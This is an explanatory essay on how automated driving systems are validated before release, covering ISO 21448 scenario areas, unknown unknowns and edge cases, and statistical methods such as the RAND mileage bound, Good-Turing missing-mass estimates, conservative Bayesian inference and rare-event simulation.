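# Unknown unknowns in the safety validation of automated vehicles

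## How automated vehicles are tested before release, and what "unknown unknown" means

Safety validation means gathering evidence, before a vehicle enters service, that it will be safe enough in use. For a conventional car, most of that evidence concerns machinery such as the brakes, steering and airbags, because a human does the driving. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) points out that this driver is responsible for handling the situations the car's designers did not foresee.

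An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all of the driving within stated limits, with no human supervising from the driver's seat. Its maker therefore needs evidence about the driving as well as the vehicle, and gets much of it by checking the ADS against a large collection of traffic situations. The collection is always incomplete, and while many of the missing situations are harmless, a few could kill someone. In this field, an unknown unknown is a situation that can make the ADS behave dangerously but that nobody had identified as dangerous by the time of release.

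### What an ADS is and where it may drive

An automated driving system (ADS) has sensors (cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser light), software that estimates what surrounds the vehicle and plans a path, and actuators that steer, brake and accelerate. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, note that makers use machine learning for perception and planning. Engineers train this software on examples instead of writing out every rule, and it may react unpredictably to events unlike those examples.

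The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) sets out the usual scale of automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human driver watches the road. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system needs no one ready to take over as long as it stays within its limits, and a Level 5 system would have no such limits.

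The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system (ADS) is designed to drive, including places, road types, speeds, weather and times of day. It reduces the testing needed, since a company that runs its taxis only on dry streets in one city doesn't have to test them on icy mountain roads. But an ODD includes only the conditions that somebody thought to name, and a taxi on those streets can still meet things that aren't listed, such as a loose mattress, a funeral procession or a child in a Halloween costume.

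### The route to release

Engineers start with a hazard analysis. They ask which behaviours of the vehicle could hurt someone (such as braking hard for no reason or failing to yield), how severe the harm would be, and what in the design could cause the behaviour. They also set an acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk they will tolerate. One of ISO's examples is one accident per a given number of kilometres, which engineers derive from traffic statistics.

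Next, testers need scenarios, which are described sequences of events on the road and serve as the unit of testing. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) gives a simple example in which a vehicle drives through a city at between 20 and 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses the street at between 2 and 6 km/h. This is a "logical" scenario because it specifies ranges. To run it, testers choose exact values, which makes it a "concrete" scenario. Because the ranges are continuous, testers can only sample them. Steps of 1 km/h for the vehicle and 0.5 km/h for the pedestrian already give 41 × 9 = 369 concrete scenarios. Adding three more quantities with ten values each, such as the pedestrian's starting distance, the rain and the height of the sun, raises the total for this one crossing to 369,000.

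Birkemeyer and colleagues sorted 159 articles on how logical scenarios are created and found that most work from data, for example by reconstructing recorded traffic. Other methods rely on experts, combine small building blocks systematically, or use an optimiser to search for the values that leave the vehicle the least room to drive. The scenario set is everything the maker checks before release, whatever its source.

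Most of this testing happens in simulation, where engineers can run many scenarios and a collision injures nobody. However, simulated rain and pedestrians may differ from real ones. UN News (2026) reports that new United Nations rules for ADSs require makers to show that their virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria. Testing on a closed track uses real sensors and real tyres but allows far fewer runs. Makers then test on public roads with a safety driver, a trained person at the wheel who takes over when something goes wrong. This is the only stage where nobody chooses the situations in advance, so it is the most likely to reveal something no engineer had scripted. The proposed UN global technical regulation requires virtual, track and real-world tests, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

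Companies arrange these steps differently. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has published more about its process than most. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) lists hazard analysis, scenario-based verification and simulated deployments as the company's checks on driving behaviour.

Assessors need a way to turn test results into a pass or fail decision. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a procedure in which they sample the scenarios, score each outcome, and fail the ADS outright if it breaks a prescriptive rule. If it breaks none, they estimate how likely and how severe its failures would be and compare the result with a tolerable level. According to the session notes on GlobalAutoRegs, the UN drafts put less weight on strict tests of this kind and more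 on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring in service and the safety case.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a developer might claim that the ADS yields to pedestrians at crossings, explain why the chosen tests bear on that claim, and attach the results. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, contrasts this approach with a single pass-or-fail performance figure. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations notified governments of a draft regulation for approving automated vehicles, which counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months (United Nations, 2026).

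The last step is the release decision. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written for Waymo, treats this decision as an assessment of residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures. Residual risk has to fall below the level that counts as unreasonable. ISO defines unreasonable risk by reference to "valid societal moral concepts", which are hard to quantify. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that UN and EU rules already in force use human driving performance as the baseline. Waymo applies twelve criteria of its own, and its *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to decide that a vehicle is ready.

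Whatever the criteria, the decision to release a vehicle concerns its future driving. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), Waymo's framework treats safety at release as "an acceptable prediction".

### Faults, insufficiencies and the four groups of scenarios

The older of the two main safety standards, ISO 26262, deals with faults in electrical and electronic equipment, such as a failed sensor, an overheating processor or a software bug. It rests on the assumption that the vehicle would be safe if everything worked as intended.

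That assumption can fail, and ISO 21448 covers the cases where it does. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway, although no part has broken. The system has a "performance insufficiency", in this case inaccurate perception. ISO calls the feature of the scenario that sets off the dangerous response a "triggering condition". The specification can also be insufficient. If the requirements omit an uncommon road sign, the ADS may not respond to it properly, however well its cameras work. ISO adds that either kind of insufficiency may be known or unknown at any point in the system's life.

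ISO 21448 sorts all scenarios accordingly, by whether anyone knows of them and whether they lead the system into hazardous behaviour. Patel and colleagues give the numbering:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Much of the work before release moves scenarios from one area of this table to another. Searching and road testing turn unknown scenarios into known ones. Redesigning the system makes known hazardous scenarios harmless, and narrowing the ODD keeps the vehicle from encountering some of them. ISO asks that the likelihood of meeting an unknown hazardous scenario (Area 3) be "sufficiently small", but it does not require that none remain.

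Birkemeyer and colleagues observe that the standard suggests sixteen methods for evaluating residual risk but no metric for how completely a set of scenarios covers the real world. They also conclude that none of the established techniques for producing scenarios, in the literature up to the end of 2022, meets the standard's requirements. Their criticism seems fair, because a tester can count the scenarios in Areas 1 and 2 but can only estimate the size of Area 3.

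Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the ADS as much as on the road. A low sun that blinds one system may not affect another with different sensors, so the same scenario can fall in Area 1 of the table for one company and Area 3 for its competitor.

### Unknown unknowns, mishandled hazards and edge cases

Unknown unknowns are only one kind of uncertainty about the road. An engineer may know that pedestrians sometimes step out between parked cars, and roughly how often, but not when the next one will. Or she may know that fog weakens a lidar signal but not yet have measured by how much. In both cases she knows what to study. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) distinguishes these cases from what it calls ontological uncertainty, which is complete ignorance of some relevant aspect of the system. The engineer's model leaves that aspect out, and she does not know that anything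 is missing.

A hazard that the maker knew about is still a known hazard if the vehicle handles it badly. Suppose a maker knows that its taxis must stop for a school bus with its stop arm out, tests for this, and releases the vehicle, and one of the taxis then drives past such a bus. Adding "school bus" to the scenario set would change nothing, since it was already there. News reports seldom reveal what the maker knew beforehand, so an incident that looks unforeseen may involve a hazard the maker knew about. The incident would then be evidence of poor engineering, but little evidence of whether the scenario set was complete.

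Whether a scenario counts as known can depend on how finely it is described. A manufacturer may have tested for school bus stop arms, but never for one half hidden behind a delivery van at dusk. It knew the scenario in general terms but not in detail. Any set of scenarios is complete if the descriptions are coarse enough ("there is something in the lane"), and none is complete if they are fine enough. Much of the disagreement about completeness arises because people have different levels of description in mind.

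"Edge case" is a more common and looser term than "unknown unknown". People usually use it to mean something rare or odd. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, proposes a more useful meaning. He defines an edge case as anything missing from the training data or under-represented in it, whether or not a person would find it surprising. Yellow raincoats are not rare, for example, but his team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

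An edge case can consist entirely of familiar objects. Koopman gives the example of a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any good training set will include. If the pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the vehicle should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the vehicle should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The objects are the same in both scenes, but the correct behaviour depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

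Koopman also says that any mistake by a vehicle without an equipment defect is an edge case by definition, though he grants in a footnote that some will object. This definition is too broad to help explain why a vehicle failed. A planner tuned to accept gaps that are too short, for example, can fail at an ordinary junction that is common in its training logs. The narrower definition is better, and under it edge cases and unknown unknowns overlap but are not the same. A company may know that its data contain hardly any snow, in which case snow is an edge case but not an unknown unknown.

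### Where the gaps come from

Some gaps involve things that already existed but that no one at the company imagined. Koopman has seen stop signs at naval air stations that require drivers to yield to crossing jet fighters. A larger, more ordinary class consists of new combinations of familiar things, like the hand on the pole. Thirty features of a street scene, each either present or absent, can combine in more than a billion ways. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can list the dangerous ones in advance. Koopman expects the rare events to form a heavy tail, with so many kinds that together they account for much of the risk.

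Other gaps open only after release, so even an imaginative engineer with unlimited time would have missed them. Manufacturers put new kinds of objects on the street, and legislatures and cities change the traffic rules. Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians also learn how automated vehicles behave and adapt, perhaps by cutting in front of a car they know will brake.

The manufacturer's own updates can also introduce unknown hazards, because new software can respond badly to a situation that the old software handled well. Since a scenario is hazardous only in relation to a particular system, an update can move some scenarios from Area 1 to Area 3 even if the road doesn't change. Testing the new version will catch some of these shifts, but the test scenarios will have the same kinds of gaps as before.

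### Two forms of the claim

The claim that testing at design time cannot cover deployment has a strong form and a weaker one. The strong form is that no scenario set drawn up at design time can be complete. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) come close to this in *What's Really Different with AI?*, where they argue that developers cannot foresee every situation a vehicle will meet and that uncertainty about an open world can never be eliminated. The weaker form is that nobody can show, at design time, that a given set is complete enough for the residual risk to be acceptable.

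A critic could challenge the strong form of the claim with an ODD so closed that its situations can all be listed, such as a shuttle on a fenced track, and point to years of service in which nothing outside the list occurred. A critic could also describe situations more coarsely. An ADS that stops safely for anything solid in its path can handle objects that nobody imagined, provided that its sensors detect them and stopping is the right response. A third challenge comes from formal methods. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (2022) describes a shared, machine-readable vocabulary of traffic as a way to close the gap at design time. Its logic does not treat a statement as false merely because it cannot be derived from what is known. This is a sound way to record ignorance, but it does not supply a concept missing from the vocabulary.

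The strong form is close to a truism for public roads described in fine detail. Hardly anyone in the industry denies it, but it leaves open whether the omissions matter. Koopman says the safety question is whether makers can catch enough edge cases that people will accept the rest, not whether they can catch every one.

Most of the dispute is therefore about the weaker form. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* describes what a maker would have to do to refute it, which is to determine, with high statistical confidence, the residual risk of operating in a given ODD after testing with a given set of scenarios. A maker would do that by publishing a risk estimate before release, based only on design-time evidence, and then seeing it hold in service, preferably in several cities and across several software versions. Low crash rates without such a forecast would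 be weaker evidence, because they would show only that the set had been good enough or that repairs after release had made up for its gaps, not that the maker could have known this beforehand. A single unforeseen crash does not establish the weaker form, because an acceptable level of risk still allows for some crashes. A series of failed forecasts would support it, as would unforeseen situations that kept turning up among the serious crashes at a rate no one had predicted.

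## What statistics says about testing for rare events

To show that its scenario set is complete enough, a manufacturer has to estimate the risk from situations missing from the set. The most direct evidence comes from driving the vehicle in ordinary traffic and counting failures, since that count includes failures from both known and unknown hazards. But serious failures are rare even for human drivers, so a tester needs a great many miles to learn anything about them.

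### How far a vehicle must drive without a failure

Suppose that an ADS has the same small probability R of a fatal crash in every mile, and that what happens in one mile has no bearing on the next. The probability of driving n miles without a fatal crash is then (1 − R)^n, which for small R is very close to e^(−Rn). A tester who wants to rule out a rate as high as R chooses n so that a vehicle that bad would rarely get through the test. If she wants confidence C, she sets the chance of a lucky pass at 1 − C:

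e^(−Rn) = 1 − C, and therefore n = −ln(1 − C) / R

For a tester to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below a given limit, the vehicle must drive without a failure for about three times the average distance between failures at that limit. The factor of three comes from −ln(0.05), which is about 2.996.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied this formula to U.S. traffic deaths. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the required distance is 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 vehicles, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

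That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. A vehicle exactly as safe as human drivers would pass only 5% of the time. One twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and even one ten times as safe would fail about one test in four. A tester who decides in advance to allow one death needs about 435 million miles. She can't make that allowance after the death has happened. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that extending a failed test gives an unsafe vehicle another chance to pass by luck. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet.

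Less severe events are much easier to test for. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the formula gives about 3.9 million miles, which a large test programme can manage. However, a maker can't safely infer an ADS's death rate from its injury rate, because the ratio may differ from that of American drivers, who have roughly one death for every 70 reported injuries. An ADS that avoids nearly all low-speed bumps but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian while travelling at 45 miles per hour would have a very low injury rate but a high death rate.

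ISO 21448 contains the same formula, in an example about emergency braking. Betschinske and colleagues note that the standard sets no required confidence level and that its example uses 67%. Raising the level to 99% would more than quadruple the required test distance.

### What a clean record predicts

Aircraft software engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars were tested. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. The target for a car is far less demanding. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate for human driving is about one per 3.7 million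 hours. Road testing for fatal crashes is therefore closer to feasible than equivalent testing of flight software, but still out of reach before release.

Butler and Finelli also asked whether repairing the software during the test would help. A reliability growth model fits a trend to the failure rate as engineers remove bugs, and extrapolates it. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over the first six entries in the repair log. They extended the trend to the level required for flight and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

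Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the question from the other end and asked what a period without failures allows an observer to predict. Suppose that she has no opinion about the failure rate λ and treats every value as equally plausible. After a failure-free period t₀, the plausibility of each λ is proportional to e^(−λt₀), the chance that a system with that rate would have produced such a record. Averaging the chance of surviving a further period t over all these values gives

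P(no failure in the next t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the answer is one half, so an observer with no other knowledge should give even odds that a failure-free period will be followed by another as long. A fleet with 10 million failure-free miles has an even chance of 10 million more, and only a one in ten chance of 90 million more. These numbers depend on the starting assumption that all failure rates are equally plausible, which one could dispute. Littlewood and Strigini argue that changing this assumption cannot make up a gap of several orders of magnitude. That seems right for aircraft, but the gap is smaller for cars, so the assumption matters more.

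Littlewood and Strigini also followed a command-and-control program through 130 failures, estimating its reliability at each stage. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. This happened because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so engineers remove them first. The remaining faults are rarer, take longer to find, and contribute less to the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can also introduce a new fault, that most reliability growth models ignore this possibility, and that there is no upper limit to the harm such a fault could do.

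### Two roads with the same average risk

How quickly the returns diminish depends on how the risk is divided among hazards. In two hypothetical worlds, an ADS meets a dangerous surprise once every 10,000 miles on average. World A has 100 types of hazard, and the ADS meets each type once per million miles. World B has 100,000 types, and the ADS meets each type once per billion miles. In both worlds, the manufacturer drives 10 million test miles and permanently fixes every type of hazard it meets.

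| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Types of hazard | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between encounters with one type | 1 million miles | 1 billion miles |
| Surprises before testing | 1 per 10,000 miles | 1 per 10,000 miles |
| Types met in 10 million test miles | almost certainly all 100 | about 1,000 |
| Average rate of surprises after the fixes | 1 per 220 million miles | 1 per 10,100 miles |

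In World A, the vehicle meets each type about ten times during the test. The chance of missing any particular type is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so the test removes practically all the risk. In World B, the vehicle meets only about 1% of the types, so 1,000 successful repairs reduce the risk by 1%. Removing 99% of the risk would take 4.6 million miles of driving in World A and 4.6 billion in World B.

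The example follows Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), which makes every distance a hundred times longer. World B is an extreme case of the heavy tail he describes. The two worlds look the same at the start of testing because the vehicle fails equally often in each. The manufacturer in World B can report a thousand repaired hazards, and all the repairs may be real.

Real roads presumably mix the two, with some common hazards and many rare ones. Determining how closely traffic resembles World B requires data from recorded driving. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide, and his note *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) claims only that if the tail is heavy, it could defeat a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing.

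The example also assumes that each repair removes only one type of hazard, which is probably too pessimistic. An ADS that learns to give way to one strange vehicle may cope with many others. If each of the 1,000 repairs in World B also covered 100 types chosen at random, they would remove about 63% of the risk instead of 1%. Koopman's note recommends generalising from observed events to classes of unusual situations. How far repairs generalise therefore matters as much as the number of hazards, and mileage alone doesn't show it.

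The example is also too optimistic because it spreads the hazards evenly over the miles. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives examples of surprises that arrive together, such as Halloween costumes, blizzards, wildfires and the end of daylight saving time. Ten million miles driven in summer include no blizzards. A blizzard can catch many vehicles in a city within the same hour, and because they run the same software, they may all fail in the same way before anyone can write a fix.

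### Estimating the probability of what nobody has seen

A tester doesn't know in advance which world she is in, but her log provides evidence. In World A nearly every type of hazard appears in the log about ten times, while in World B nearly every type in the log appears exactly once. When most of the types in a log have appeared only once, the next hazard she meets will probably be of a new type.

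I. J. Good and Alan Turing turned this intuition into an estimate. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces it to their attempts to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. The quantity of interest is the missing mass, the probability that the next event will be of a type not yet seen. The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of types seen exactly once, N₁, by the number of events observed, N:

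estimated missing mass = N₁ / N

To see why this works, take a type that makes up a share p of all events. The probability that it doesn't appear in N events is (1 − p)^N. If it doesn't appear, it adds p to the missing mass, so its average contribution is p(1 − p)^N. The probability that it appears exactly once is Np(1 − p)^(N − 1). The estimate divides this by N, which gives p(1 − p)^(N − 1), almost the same as the average contribution. The estimate is therefore nearly right on average, regardless of how many types there are or how their probabilities are distributed.

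In 10 million miles, a tester in either world logs about 1,000 encounters with hazards, if she keeps recording types that the engineers have already fixed. In World B, about 990 of those encounters involve a type seen only once, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of 0.99. In World A, the expected number of types seen once is about 0.05, which gives 0.00005. (A single log from World A will usually contain no such type and give an estimate of zero.) Multiplying each missing mass by the original rate of one surprise per 10,000 miles gives the last row of the table above.

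With this simple rule, a tester can distinguish two cases that the overall failure rate could not separate, without knowing how many hazards exist. But the rule's precision is limited. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the worst-case mean squared error is about 0.61/N, so with 1,000 encounters the typical error can be as large as 0.025. That is precise enough to tell 0.99 from nearly zero, but not to guarantee a missing mass below one in a thousand, the kind of figure a safety argument would need.

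The estimate also depends on how the tester sorts events into types. The estimated missing mass is 1 if she treats all 1,000 encounters as unique, since each is then a singleton, and 0 if she files them all under "object in the lane". This is the earlier disagreement about levels of description, and the formula does not determine which level is right. A sensible rule is to put two events in the same type only if fixing one would also fix the other, but the tester may not know this until she tries. A hazard that passes without a crash, a hard brake or an alarm may also never enter the log.

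Recent work has adapted the idea to decisions about releasing AI systems. The basic estimate applies when the tester fixes the sample size beforehand, but developers usually check results as they arrive and stop when the results look good enough. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) provides a bound on the missing mass that stays valid however often the developer checks. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) counts conditions with too few examples as well as those with none, since a machine-learning system that has encountered snow only twice is hardly better prepared for it than one that has never encountered it.

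### What prior evidence can buy

The even-chance result applies to an observer who knows only a vehicle's mileage. A real assessor also has hazard analyses, simulation results and experience with earlier models. In Bayesian statistics, she can include this knowledge as a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate seemed before the test. The test results then revise it. However, a complete prior is a curve covering all possible failure rates, and few engineers can defend more than a point or two on it. The rest of the curve may determine the answer.

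In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a prior belief she can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate". She then calculates with the prior least favourable to the vehicle among all those that fit this belief. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) developed a variant for automated vehicles in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, arguing that earlier calculations of the miles required had ignored everything known before the road test.

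For a test without failures, the least favourable prior has a simple form. Let p be the rate that the assessor wants to rule out, ε the much lower rate in her statement, and θ her confidence in it. The worst case places probability θ exactly at ε, and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, where a vehicle is unacceptable but as likely as an unacceptable vehicle can be to survive the test. After n clean miles, the odds that the vehicle is acceptable are

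θ / (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

The table shows how many clean miles she then needs to be 95% confident that the vehicle is no worse than human drivers, when ε is a hundredth of the human death rate.

| Prior confidence θ | Failure-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports the same reduction in test mileage, from 275 million miles to 69 million. A prior confidence of 50% reduces the mileage very little, while an assessor who starts at 95% doesn't need the test. Most of the final confidence therefore comes from whatever justified the prior. Because the method is conservative, it can require far more miles than other methods when people die during the test. In a case with 43 deaths, it required 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other statistical methods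 in the comparison.

A confidence of 90% could come from the maker's record with earlier vehicles. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, after n successes in n attempts and with no other knowledge, the expected probability of success on the next attempt is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so reaching 90% takes eight successes. Each success would have to be a vehicle shown to meet the same extreme target, and the new vehicle would have to resemble the earlier ones in the ways that matter. No maker of driverless vehicles is close to such a record. Betschinske and colleagues find no standard method for turning expert knowledge into a prior, and recommend that testers treat all rates as equally plausible until there is one.

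An assessor whose prior is 90% confidence that an ADS is a hundred times safer than a human driver also assumes that its unknown hazards are few, rare or mild. In World B that assumption would be false, and the assessor could not discover this from a hazard analysis, which lists only the hazards that somebody thought of.

Tests can also be correlated, so a million failure-free miles on the same sunny commuter route provide much less evidence than a million independent trials. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends conservative inference to correlated tests and finds, surprisingly, that observing some failures can allow confidence in a reliability target to grow towards certainty. A possible explanation is that scattered failures are evidence that the tests sampled varied conditions, whereas an unbroken run of successes might be one easy test repeated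 many times.

Even a weak prior can support a modest forecast. By the even-chance formula, a fleet with 10 million clean miles has a 91% chance of completing one million more. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a proposal by Bishop and colleagues called "confidence bootstrapping", which applies conservative inference in this way. The maker starts with a small deployment, forecasts failure-free operation over a limited period, and expands as evidence accumulates. This is a sensible way to limit early harm, but using it means accepting the weaker form of the claim about design-time testing, because much of the evidence arrives after release.

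### Ways of testing faster

Many proposals for shortening the test replace some of the driving with simulation or calculation. Each relies on an assumption about the rare events that the tester doesn't observe.

In adversarial testing, an algorithm searches simulated traffic for disturbances that make the system fail, such as a badly timed cut-in or a burst of sensor noise. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Only the third gives a residual risk. A search for any failure can produce hundreds of crashes without showing how often they would happen in real traffic.

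Koopman objects to simulation and closed-track testing because each "only tests things you have thought of". This is slightly too strong, because a search algorithm can combine familiar objects and behaviours in ways no engineer imagined, and such combinations make up a large class of unknown hazards. But the algorithm can't add an object or behaviour that the simulator lacks. Adversarial testing therefore assumes that dangerous rare events are new combinations of things somebody has already modelled.

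Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by simulating the event more often than it would occur and correcting for the difference. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car in one simulated trip out of 10,000. The tester makes this happen in every second trip, which is 5,000 times too often, so she counts each resulting crash as 1/5,000 of a crash. The weighted total is correct on average and takes far fewer runs. In a related technique, multilevel splitting, the tester keeps the simulated trips that came closest to a crash, varies them, and repeats the process. If there are six steps, each with a one in ten chance, the final event has a chance of one in a million.

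*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) combined the two techniques to test OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial Level 2 system for highways. It estimated one failure per 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations that ordinary random sampling would have needed. The reduction is larger for rarer events. Ordinary random sampling takes around 100 million runs to estimate a one-in-a-million probability to within about 10%.

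But the estimate depends on what Norden and colleagues call the base distribution, a model of normal traffic that they learned from recordings of human drivers. If the model gives an event zero probability, the event never occurs in the simulation, and no reweighting can correct for its absence. If the model makes an event ten times too rare, its contribution to the estimated risk is ten times too small. The method examines the model's tail very efficiently, but it assumes that this tail matches that of real traffic. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, had made a similar point about fast computers. These make very long tests feasible, so the main doubt shifts from the length of the test to whether the simulated environment and the program that judges the results are trustworthy.

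Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, explain why these techniques have worked mainly on simple scenes. They use "curse of rarity" to mean that safety-critical events are so infrequent that most driving data contain almost no information about them, and the data required grow rapidly as the events become rarer. This affects training as well as testing. Under their assumptions, if only one example in a million is informative, a learning algorithm's estimate of how to improve has a variance at least a million times larger when it uses all the data than when it uses only the informative examples. Importance sampling is one of the standard methods for dealing with rarity, but its error can grow exponentially with the number of variables. A handful of variables may be enough to describe a cut-in on a straight road, but describing a city junction requires the position,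 speed and intentions of everyone in it, plus the weather and the light.

With extreme value theory, a tester can estimate the probability of a crash from near-crashes in real driving, which are more common. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate the size of a thousand-year flood from a century of river levels. The tester chooses a threat metric, such as how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision, and keeps the events above a high threshold. Under fairly general conditions, the probability that such an event exceeds the threshold by more than y is approximately (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ sets the scale and ξ describes how slowly the tail thins out. The tester fits σ and ξ to the near-crashes, then uses the formula to estimate the probability of reaching the value at which a collision becomes unavoidable.

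Åsljung (2022) tested several threat metrics in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* and found that one based on the point where a collision becomes unavoidable gave the most credible estimates. Betschinske and colleagues report that estimates from this line of work agreed with traffic statistics and required much less driving than counting crashes, but depended heavily on the metric.

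Extrapolating from near-crashes to crashes works only if crashes are more extreme versions of near-crashes. That is plausible for following too closely or braking late, but much less so for perception failures. If the software doesn't detect a person in an unusual costume, the vehicle may drive normally until it hits someone, without a series of increasingly severe near-crashes first. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that software failures come from specific combinations of events rather than too much of some measurable stress, so engineers cannot assume that behaviour changes smoothly. Extreme value theory may therefore work better for risks that resemble human driving error than for unknown unknowns, where it may work poorly.

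Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways of reducing the test distance, including most of those above. One of the better ones splits a rare harm into a chain of more common events. If only one unintended braking in a hundred leads to a rear-end collision, a tester can allow a hundred times as many brakings as collisions, and needs about a hundredth of the distance to check the rate. The tester counts brakings whatever triggered them, so unknown triggers are included. But she has to name the dangerous behaviour first and know that the one-in-a-hundred ratio will still hold for the new system. Most makers rely on scenario-based testing, but nobody has established how many miles of driving a given set of scenarios is equivalent to. This approach also assumes that an ADS that passes at 30 and 31 miles per hour would pass at 30.5, and research has shown that this kind of smoothness doesn't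 always hold. They conclude that all ten methods have substantial shortcomings and that none can fully replace road testing.

### When the road changes after release

All these estimates treat the test miles and the miles after release as samples from one distribution, an assumption statisticians call stationarity. The mileage formula treats R as constant, and the Good-Turing estimate requires the next event to come from the same source as the previous N. Importance sampling relies on a traffic model that makes the same assumption, and extreme value theory needs it to apply the fitted curve to future miles. Conservative Bayesian inference is conservative about the value of the failure rate but, in its basic form, still treats the rate as fixed.

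For many purposes the assumption is harmless. A light bulb manufacturer can test a sample this month and predict next month's failures, because lamps and sockets hardly change. But for an ADS, the assumption holds only if hazards stay as frequent as they were during the test and the vehicle keeps responding to them in the same way. New objects, new traffic rules and people adapting to the vehicle change how often hazards occur, and the maker's updates change how the vehicle responds.

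Suppose that in World A, where testing had removed almost all the risk, ten new types of hazard appear in the year after release, each as common as the old ones. The vehicle now encounters a hazard of a type absent from the test log once every 100,000 miles, instead of once every 220 million. Such hazards make up about 9% of those it encounters. The Good-Turing estimate of this share, made at release, was 0.00005, which is too low by a factor of about 2,000, although the tester made no mistake in her sampling or arithmetic. A longer test before release would not have helped, because the new hazards didn't exist yet.

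Software updates also limit what test miles can show. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that test miles support a reliability claim only if the vehicle drove them with the same version of the software. According to Koopman's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), one weakness of the RAND calculation is that each update, perhaps weekly, and each change in the operating environment may invalidate earlier experience. To drive 275 million miles in the week between updates, a manufacturer would need about 65,000 test vehicles running day and night at 25 miles per hour. RAND's 100 vehicles would take 12.5 years, and traffic would change during that time.

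Some earlier evidence remains useful after a change, because most of the road stays the same from one month to the next and most updates alter only a small part of the software. Makers can replay old recordings through new software, which Betschinske and colleagues describe as common practice, though they warn that older data become less relevant as traffic changes. A statistician could also let the failure rate vary over time, but Butler and Finelli observed that this makes the problem harder, because she must then estimate a separate rate for each period with less data.

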